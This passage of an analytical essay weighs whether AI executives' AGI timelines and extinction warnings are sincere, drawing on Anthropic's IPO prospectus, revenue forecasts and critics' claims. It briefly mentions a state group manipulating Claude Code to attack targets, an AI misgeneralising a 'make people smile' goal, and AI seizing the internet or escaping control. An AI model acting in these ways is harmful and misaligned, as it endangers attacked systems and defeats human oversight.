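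These warnings describe what could happen, without dates or probabilities. The closest thing to an AGI forecast is in the business plan. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks Anthropic downplays the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

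Readers can't infer much about Anthropic's private beliefs from the warnings. Under Section 11, a company can be liable for leaving out an important risk, but buyers seem unlikely to win damages because it listed one too many. Lawyers therefore include almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Before the filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor in the same style, with "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

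### What investors could sue over

The statutory safe harbour for forecasts excludes IPOs, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's prospectus. But courts have long held that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, the prospectus expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino didn't, but the investors lost their lawsuit because the prospectus had also warned in detail that it might not. Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings give its forecasts similar protection.

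Warnings can also create liability if they are out of date. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook because the company had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic avoided this problem in at least one case. Alongside its warning about cyberattacks, it told investors that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, NDTV Profit reports.

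If Anthropic did leave out something important, such as an internal forecast that contradicted its stated beliefs, buyers wouldn't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Their damages would be limited, however, because Section 11 measures a loss from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. Someone who bought at that price and sold at $70 before suing would have lost $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13. In early December the shares were trading about 45 per cent above the offering price, so buyers who still held them had no loss to claim.

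Investors also have limited time to sue. They must do so within three years of the offering under Section 11, which for Anthropic means by November 2029, and within five years of the false statement under Rule 10b-5. A three-year AGI forecast made at the time of the IPO could be checked only as the Section 11 period ended. A forecast for 2035 could not be checked until years after both periods had ended, so investors could sue over it only if other evidence, such as a leaked email, showed in time that the company had misled them.

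Securities law protects people who buy and sell securities, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm own no Anthropic shares. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore the probability of extinction, even though it matters to everyone else. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) calls for a second prospectus that covers the risks to the public. To give it the same legal force as the first, lawmakers would have to decide who could sue over it.

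Anthropic's legal form goes some way towards this. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he never meant to do this, he was lying, and a false statement of intention can be fraud. But investors would struggle to prove what he intended. They would also find it hard to show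 that he had broken the promise, because he left Anthropic to decide how long is necessary, and a court might well call his statement puffery.

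## Applying the checks to AI leaders' timelines

In January 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies said AGI was a few years away, though they meant different things by the term.

Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI had historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) gives another of the company's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and notes that the post gave no date. At about the same time, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term".

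Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer. It works alone for hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come "as early as 2026" but might also take far longer. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that such capabilities would arrive in the next two to three years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the computing power behind it, held for "only a year or two longer".

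How far Amodei's date has slipped depends on which statements one compares. His January 2025 estimate of two to three years meant 2027 or the start of 2028, and his June 2026 estimate of a year or two meant mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the window moved by about half a year in 17 months. Starting from 2026 exaggerates the slip, because 2026 was the earliest year he thought possible, while his June estimate was of when powerful AI was likely.

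Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that AGI could be "as soon as 10 years" away. By January 2025 he was saying it was "probably three to five years away", which means 2028 to 2030. By AGI he usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, which is a stricter test than outperforming people at most paid work.

Yann LeCun disagrees with all three about the method, though by early 2025 he too was talking about AGI in "several years". Now that he has his own company, AMI Labs, he gains if investors come to doubt the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

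Altman has since become vaguer. Two weeks after the blog post, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations "100x", Fortune (2025) reported. On 1 December 2026 he told an Amazon conference that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports no AGI date from the talk.

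### Why they might say it

One reason to suspect AI leaders of misreporting their timelines is that they need money. In January 2025 OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had reportedly projected that its annual losses could reach $14 billion by 2026, and needed investors to cover them. OpenAI also defined AGI differently for different audiences. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as a system capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion, and left the decision to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once the board decided that AGI had arrived, so the contract gave OpenAI a reason to call AGI near and Microsoft a reason to call it distant. Time reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has called "categorical declarations" about reaching AGI on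 today's hardware "ungrounded", which may have been right, though he also had a stake in the question.

Loose definitions also protect a speaker from being proved wrong. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, published in December 2026, notes that many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here. An executive who predicted AGI by 2029 can claim to have been right by adopting a definition under which it has already arrived.

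Motivated belief would lead these executives to give the same dates without lying. They make their case to investors, recruits and governments every week, and the debaters who had argued one side for an hour were still more convinced of it the next day. Amodei seems aware of this danger, since he wrote in 2024 that he avoided dwelling on AI's benefits partly because it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments. He applied that rule to benefits but kept naming dates.

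The evidence changed in late 2024, which supports the view that the leaders believed their forecasts. OpenAI had begun training models to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers. Its o1 model matched people with doctorates on a test of difficult science questions, on which GPT-4 had done little better than guessing a year earlier. In December OpenAI announced a successor, o3, and claimed it could solve a quarter of a set of mathematics problems that almost every earlier model had failed to solve. Someone with nothing to sell could reasonably have predicted an earlier date after seeing those results.

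### Is a near date bad marketing?

A common argument for the executives' sincerity is that a liar would have chosen a vaguer date. Everyone will be able to see in 2027 whether powerful AI has arrived, whereas a forecast of "within a generation" would attract attention without the risk of embarrassment.

The argument is weaker when the date is hedged. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined Anthropic's forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 per cent. Anthropic sometimes wrote "we expect" and sometimes "could", so he couldn't tell what probability it had in mind and assumed it meant about 50 per cent.

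If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the miss favours Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's by less than two to one (0.94/0.5), because he gave that outcome a 94 per cent chance and Anthropic gave it 50. If "could" meant only 25 per cent, the miss favours his view by just five to four (0.94/0.75). If powerful AI does arrive in time, that favours Anthropic's view by more than eight to one (0.5/0.06). A company that names an early date with a hedge therefore risks losing a little credibility for the chance to gain a lot, whether or not it believes the forecast.

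Investors can also put in money before a forecast's deadline. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, as thezvi reports from its prospectus, and it raised more by selling shares to the public in November, before the early 2027 deadline. Some speakers lose little even when their forecasts fail repeatedly. Elon Musk promised year after year that fully self-driving cars were about to arrive, and he kept finding investors.

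The argument from checkability is much stronger for a forecast that is both short-term and unhedged. In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That could be checked by September, long before the public share sale, and a liar could have impressed the same audience with a safer forecast of "within two years".

### Company money and private decisions

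Anthropic appears to act on its forecast. thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, including about $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Signing these contracts would be reckless if its managers privately expected AI to stall.

But the contracts would also pay off without AGI if demand for ordinary AI products kept growing, so they don't show whether someone who signs them expects powerful AI in 2027 or a very good coding assistant. They also impress investors, and other companies carry much of the risk. CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* reports the broker's estimate that only about 20 per cent of the computing capacity deployed by 2030 will require Anthropic's own capital spending. Cloud providers and suppliers will finance most of the rest.

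Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. The company created special voting shares for employees and allots them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares each has pledged. Someone who gives shares away has less to gain personally from an exaggerated forecast, so the pledge makes greed a weaker explanation for such a forecast. However, a donor who cares about the charity still has a stake, because they want the shares to be worth as much as possible.

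LeCun's move from Meta to his own company is slightly better evidence, because he left a senior position to build on a view he had already defended in public. But he could also expect that view to help him raise money, so he now has much to gain from persuading others.

Hassabis's case is harder to judge because Google funds DeepMind's research from the profits of an established business. If he is wrong about 2030, shareholders bear the cost.

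### What investors heard

When Altman and Amodei made their January 2025 claims, their companies were also giving investors revenue forecasts. OpenAI expected its first profit in 2029, when its annual revenue could reach $100 billion. An Anthropic projection put its 2027 revenue at $34.5 billion. For comparison, Microsoft's annual revenue was already about $250 billion. Sceptics argued that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" should earn far more than the companies were forecasting, and concluded that investors were hearing the real forecast while the public was hearing hype.

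One reply is that revenue lags behind what AI can do. Businesses take time to adopt new tools, rival models drive down prices, and a company whose AI had become good at research might use its chips to improve the AI before selling more of it. Another is that OpenAI kept its figures low because investors would not have believed higher ones. But if Altman believed that AGI would multiply revenue and left that out to sound sensible, he misled investors instead of the public.

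An executive can also give both forecasts honestly. Suppose she sees a 40 per cent chance of AGI by January 2029, and expects revenue that year of $1 trillion with AGI and $100 billion without it. She can truthfully present $100 billion as her main case because it is the more likely figure, although the probability-weighted average is $460 billion (0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 100). If she thinks AGI is more likely than not, her honest main case becomes $1 trillion.

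Altman said "probably", so on these numbers his two forecasts conflict unless he expected AGI to earn little at first, as he suggested in December 2024. He said then that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", and that the world would go on in "mostly the same way". This makes his statements consistent, but only because the AGI he describes is much less impressive than listeners are likely to imagine. Saying that AGI is near without explaining this every time comes close to paltering.

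The Microsoft definition creates a similar conflict. If OpenAI expected no profit until 2029, it could hardly have earned $100 billion in profits by the end of Trump's term. The contract reportedly required only a system *capable* of generating that sum, so the board could have declared AGI before the profits arrived. Still, the term "AGI" meant different things in OpenAI's public statements and in its contract with Microsoft.

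Events since then have not supported the sceptics' version of the revenue argument. Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the bank estimates Anthropic's 2026 revenue at about $52 billion, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic will pass its 2027 projection a year early. The cautious figures given to investors were too low, and so less accurate than sceptics assumed. A company trying to deceive investors would not usually underpromise by that much.

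Investors also accept larger numbers now. Goldman forecasts Anthropic revenue of $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and about $685 billion in 2030, which is nearly 150 times the 2025 figure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). New Street expects $505 billion in 2030. Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). An executive therefore can't easily claim that a 2030 forecast has to stay near $100 billion to be believed.

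Even these forecasts don't assume that AI suddenly transforms the economy. In Goldman's figures, revenue grows 2.6-fold in 2027, about 1.8-fold a year in 2028 and 2029, and about 1.5-fold in 2030, so growth slows in the years when Amodei expects powerful AI. A shortage of chips may partly explain this, since a company can sell only as much work as its chips can do. New Street expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 5 to 30 gigawatts by 2030. The forecasts come from analysts at other firms, one of which was helping to sell the shares, so they can't be compared with Amodei's statements as if he had made both.

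### Three wordings from one company

Anthropic's statements differ from one another even without the revenue figures. In March 2025 it sent recommendations on AI policy to the White House and published a blog post about them. The recommendations said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while the post said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, but as Greenblatt noted for Redwood Research, the essay had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

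Anthropic wanted officials to act, so if it had been tailoring its forecast, we would expect it to give them the more alarming version. It gave them the milder one, though it also stated flatly in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". All three documents were public, so anyone could compare them. Most likely, several people wrote them and one writer changed "could" to "will". That was careless, and it overstated the forecast where most readers would see it, but it is weak evidence about what Amodei believed.

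OpenAI has gone further in matching its public and internal dates. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that it aimed to have automated AI research by March 2028. He said that OpenAI was sharing the dates it used for planning, and that they might well be wrong. If this is true, comparing the dates OpenAI gives the public with those its managers use would show no gap. But companies often set goals they don't expect to meet to make staff work faster, so a planning goal may be earlier than anyone's best guess.

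### The emails in Musk v. Altman

Private records could settle the matter, as the Merrill Lynch emails did for several recommendations. The trial in Musk v. Altman, which ended in May 2026, produced some. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, had sued over OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure. His lawyers showed emails and diary entries from OpenAI's early years. His claims failed because he brought them too late, and nobody ruled on their merits.

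The records bear on whether OpenAI's founders were candid about money and control, but they are poor evidence about a forecast that Altman made in January 2025, because a private view of AGI from several years earlier is a different *b*. The lawyers also chose the records to prove broken promises about the company's structure and had little reason to search for a private timeline. The lack of one among the exhibits would therefore not show that Altman's public and private dates agreed.

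Critics can point to other evidence about Altman's honesty. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and two of its former members later wrote that senior leaders had complained of a "toxic culture of lying". The company's later directors rejected this, citing a law firm's investigation that attributed his removal to a loss of trust between him and the board. They also said they had found him "highly forthcoming". If the critics are right, listeners should be somewhat more suspicious of everything he says, including his predicted dates for AGI. But a person can mislead a board about company business and still believe that AGI is near.

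OpenAI's leaked revenue targets are weak evidence in the other direction. They imply that managers privately hoped for annualised revenue of about $62 billion when the company had reached only $50 billion. If managers expected to meet those targets, they were optimistic in private as well as in public.

### Before the stake

Amodei's interest in the subject began well before his career in AI. In 2007, as a doctoral student, he told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, would arrive by 2040. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* takes this from a New York Times report. The claim relies on the friend's recollection nearly two decades later, when Amodei was about to become much richer and more famous.

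If the recollection is accurate, selection explains a good deal, because Amodei already expected AI to surpass people within his lifetime and then looked for work where that view mattered. Selection doesn't explain why his date moved from 2040 to 2027. In between, he joined several AI laboratories and founded one, and AI improved enormously, so both his stake and the evidence changed. The two dates may also not refer to quite the same event, since "by 2040" was a latest date and superintelligence may be a higher bar than powerful AI.

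Comparing a leader's forecast with other people's can help show whether the evidence or the leader's stake changed it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all became more confident within about three months, just as OpenAI was announcing its reasoning models. Hassabis had less need than the other two to impress outside investors, because Google could pay for his research, yet his date moved by five years or more. New evidence therefore explains the timing of the shift better than fundraising does. This is only a rough control, since Google competes for customers and researchers, and a lab head who says "ten years" while his rivals say "three" may lose staff.

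LeCun's view also predates his company. He doubted large language models while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily to build them. His employer had little to gain from that view, so he was probably sincere. He may still be wrong. In 2022 he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly.

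### Code and the 90 per cent forecast

Amodei's forecast about code is one of the few from AI leaders with deadlines that have already passed. He expected AI to write 90 per cent of code between June and September 2025, and said that by March 2026 "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that the 90 per cent forecast had not come true, though he thought the picture was complicated.

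Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. "More than 80" usually implies less than 90, so the share was probably still below 90 per cent eight months after the deadline, at a company with every reason to use Claude. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one company, while Amodei had spoken of "the code" in general.

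Amodei was too early, but anyone who dismissed his forecast in March 2025 was further from the truth. AI's share of the company's code rose from almost nothing to a large majority in little more than a year.

Greenblatt points out that the share of lines of code written by AI has no clear relation to how much useful work gets done. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, staff estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster. A forecaster who chooses this measure can be nearly right about the number while listeners overestimate its importance.

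One missed forecast isn't enough to show bias, and the revenue projection erred in the opposite direction, which makes consistent exaggeration seem less likely. A company could easily make both errors if it understood how fast its models were improving but misjudged how quickly people would use them. A third forecast, due soon, is Amodei's warning in September 2026 that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might exist in six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News.

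### The test for early 2027

Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's description of powerful AI checkable. On his reading, such a system could do almost all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. If AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false.

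He then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. In his reconstruction, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026, and would usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer two weeks. By December it would do nearly all research engineering. He himself expected much slower progress, with AI usually completing tasks that take an engineer about a day by the end of 2026. His main reason was a trend measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths. If it continued, the best models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours by the end of 2026.

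Progress has been faster than that trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, seven months ahead of the trend, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The result counts against treating Greenblatt's 6 per cent as the evidence-based forecast, *u*, but it doesn't vindicate Amodei. Greenblatt thought that models would do worse on real company work than on METR's tasks, and roughly halved the figures to allow for this. He had also said in advance that even if AI reached the June 2026 milestones in his reconstruction, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15 per cent.

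Greenblatt thinks systems at least as capable as powerful AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and he thinks society is badly underprepared for them. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about when they will arrive. If Anthropic meant an even chance by early 2027, and Greenblatt's even chance falls between 2031 and 2035, their forecasts are four to nine years apart. Some of that gap could reflect results that Amodei has seen and Greenblatt hasn't.

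But most of Amodei's colleagues have seen those results too. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, although he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Since the whole staff went through the same hiring process, selection alone can't explain why the two men who speak most often for the company predict the earliest dates. That pattern fits both the findings of the persuasion experiments and strategic misreporting.

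### Panels of outsiders

Outside panels give much later dates. Time cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the largest such survey at the time, in which respondents collectively gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027 if science continued without interruption.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026 and also reports the views of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the expert figures imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

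The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei's requires greater brilliance, but only in "most relevant fields", and Altman's covers only most economically valuable work. A system could meet Altman's definition years before the institute's. Part of the gap of about 20 years between insiders and outsiders therefore comes from the definitions, and nobody can say how much without asking both groups the same question.

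The outsiders also have a poor recent record. The institute has said that results on AI benchmarks suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts who don't work at AI companies may see new results later than insiders do, and academics can lose standing by sounding excitable. A listener who treated the whole gap between Amodei's date and the panel's as his bias would be counting some of the panel's bias as his.

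### Where the evidence points for each speaker

In the table, "supports belief" means only that the speaker probably believes what he says. It doesn't indicate whether the belief came from the evidence, his stake or his earlier views. All the marks are weak except LeCun's for timing, which is somewhat stronger.

| Check | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the forecast | Uninformative: the company's spending would pay off without AGI | Uninformative: so would Anthropic's contracts | Uninformative: Google's shareholders bear the cost | Supports belief: he left Meta to build on his view |
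| Tells every audience the same | Supports lying: "probably" by January 2029 fits badly with $100 billion in revenue, unless his AGI is a modest one | Uninformative: the wordings differ, but all were public | Uninformative: no audience has reason to want a later date from him | Uninformative: his investors and the public want the same answer |
| Private records | Uninformative: the trial concerned other promises | Uninformative: nothing private about his 2027 date has come out | Uninformative | Uninformative |
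| Timing | Supports belief: rivals with different stakes moved when he did | Supports belief: he expected transformative AI long before he had a company | Supports belief: his date moved although Google could fund him | Supports belief: he held the view against his employer's interest |
| Record of errors | Uninformative: he has given few dates that could fail | Supports belief: a liar would hardly have set a six-month deadline for code | Uninformative: his window runs to 2030 | Uninformative: his 2022 mistake could easily have been sincere |

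## Applying the checks to AI leaders' claims about risk

Forecasting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money. A warning that AI could kill everyone looks like bad publicity, so some listeners take it as sincere. Critics reply that such warnings also benefit the companies, though they disagree about how.

### What the critics allege

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he thinks its hidden goal is regulation that would sideline its competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. By September 2026 he was blaming calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", ABC News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had already accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,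 of lobbying for regulatory capture "against open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025) quotes the company's statement.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, made a narrower complaint in June 2026. He said the labs' talk of a possible slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing", intended to calm a public backlash against AI.

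Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell the product, "intentional or not". He writes that companies valued so highly need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. The columnist Parmy Olson had made a similar case in April, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She adds that, according to studies going back to the 1940s, speakers persuade sceptical audiences better when they admit weaknesses in their own case.

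All of these charges could be true even if the executives believe what they say. Serazio explicitly allows that they may be sincere. Sacks alleges a hidden motive, but a person can believe a danger is real and also welcome the harm that rules against it would do to his rivals. Suppose a new law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing. That is about 0.1 per cent of the $52 billion in revenue that Goldman expects Anthropic to earn in 2026, but it would bankrupt a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Anthropic would benefit from the law even if Amodei had asked for it only because he feared the danger.

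Serazio's own research counts against part of his argument, because it suggests that AI companies don't expect fear to win customers, though it may still impress investors. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials promise help with book clubs and fan letters, while executives give the warnings in essays, interviews and speeches to the United Nations.

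### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the critics' stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that experts without ties to the big companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority. He says that most of the researchers surveyed were academics with no company affiliation.

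Surveys like this can exaggerate concern if worried people are more likely to answer. If 40 per cent of researchers held the worried view, and 15 per cent of them replied compared with 10 per cent of the others, the survey would show 50 per cent. Even 40 per cent would be hard to explain as the marketing of a few companies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tested for this bias in the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have made people underrate it.

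The survey shows widespread worry outside the companies, but it doesn't show that outsiders worry "just as much", because it didn't compare them with company staff. The result Alexander cites also has no time limit, so it would include both a researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within the next few centuries and one who expects extinction by 2030.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and turned to warning the public in 2023. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but by his own account this is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google. The better reason to cite Hinton is therefore that he gave up a job to speak freely.

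Paul Christiano is less independent than he looks in the list. He left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50". But in 2017 he and Amodei were all of OpenAI's safety team, and they had written a well-known paper on AI safety together. Agreement between colleagues who shaped each other's views is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and gives an 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, now runs a non-profit that warns about AI. Alexander co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with him, so Alexander also has a stake in this dispute, though apparently not a financial one.

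### Would a plot be foolish?

Alexander's third reason deserves some weight. Warnings invite regulation and alarm the public. President Trump has also dismissed talk of AI's danger to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and a company trying to capture regulators would not usually antagonise the government that appoints them.

If warnings were good for business, we would also expect more technology bosses to give them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, reviewed public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly said AI threatened humanity's existence. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules. Their opposition fits badly with a plan to use regulation against smaller rivals, although a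 company can oppose a state law and still want a federal one it helps to write.

The comparison is limited because these companies don't all sell the same thing. Microsoft and Amazon make money from existing customers who want reliable software. A young company that has to persuade investors to fund years of losses may gain more from sounding momentous. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus also didn't ruin its record share sale, and a plan to benefit from such warnings doesn't have to be clever if they do the company so little harm.

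A public warning is weaker evidence that an executive is worried when unworried executives would often issue one too. Suppose a listener starts out thinking an executive is equally likely to be privately worried or unworried. If 60 per cent of worried executives and 20 per cent of unworried ones would issue a warning, hearing one raises the probability that he is worried to 75 per cent (0.6/0.8). If warnings are so profitable that half of unworried executives would issue them, the probability rises only to 55 per cent (0.6/1.1).

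### What Amodei said in 2013

The strongest evidence against a plot would be a warning given before anyone could profit from it. Alexander says Amodei first discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a conversation in October 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and links to a 62-page transcript.

The conversation did take place. MIRI (2014) lists the participants, who included Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. But Amodei spent most of the conversation doubting Yudkowsky's account of the danger.

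Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. Its programmers see it work thousands of times and trust it. Once powerful enough, it covers the world with smiling faces and nobody is happy. In the summary that all the participants approved, Amodei and the Stanford computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt call failures of this kind "implausible". According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei thought an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of happiness, so it would be strange for it to have such a crude goal.

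He also suggested that many AIs that could have ended the world would fail first because they would misunderstand the world, so being safe and working properly might go together. Yudkowsky answered that an AI must work to be safe, but could work without being safe. Amodei accepted that an AI's values might go wrong if its designers were careless, and said that an AI that planned around how people would react to it seemed dangerous to him. But he expected that designers could reduce such risks significantly, and he doesn't warn anywhere in the transcript that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

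So Alexander is right that Amodei took the subject seriously before he had any money in it, but wrong to say that his warnings are the same now as they were then. If anything, Amodei's early view resembles the more hopeful half of what he says now. According to El Destape's *El director de Anthropic denunció que se ocultaron los riesgos*, he said in September 2026 that the chance of something bad happening is very low if people build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way.

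Altman's record fits Alexander's claim better. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, he wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he said "We face existential risk", but that November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction at all. Two years later he again acknowledged that AI might escape human control. Obsolete attributes the softening to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that his views may have changed. Either way, he toned down the warning while OpenAI was raising billions, which is the opposite of what Serazio's argument predicts.

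### What an early warning leaves open

Amodei's stake can't explain the mild concern he voiced in 2013, but his worry grew while he was building a career in AI safety. By 2017, when he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate, he was leading OpenAI's safety team. He had no company yet, but his job already depended on the danger being worth taking seriously.

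Hinton and Bengio offer a rough comparison for Amodei. In 2023 both moved from building the technology to warning about it. Hinton did so after leaving a well-paid post, and Bengio said that he regretted his life's work. Since they had little to gain from changing their minds, the progress of AI probably explains much of the change in Amodei's view as well as theirs.

Selection is still a possible explanation. MIRI describes Amodei and the others as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and takes AI risk seriously. Someone who spends a day discussing whether superintelligence will destroy the world is far more likely than the average biophysicist to found a company that puts safety first. Founders from such a group may be more worried than the evidence warrants, or they may have thought harder about the problem.

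Early concern is also not evidence for a second belief that the founders need, that their own company should build the technology. Altman, Musk and Amodei each warned that AI might be catastrophic and then helped to start a company that develops it. If each of them thinks his is the safest of the leading companies, at least two are mistaken. They may instead believe only that the industry is safer with them in it, and all three could be right. But nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether the company has made it safer.

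This second belief meets every condition that favours motivated belief. The evidence is ambiguous, no result will ever settle it, and Amodei repeats it to staff, investors and governments who have their own reasons to agree. The belief also became useful to him when he founded a company. He said in 2025 that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are trustworthy and sincere, and that he had started Anthropic because those qualities were lacking elsewhere. People tend to flatter themselves in such comparisons with others, as the overconfident participants in Munich did.

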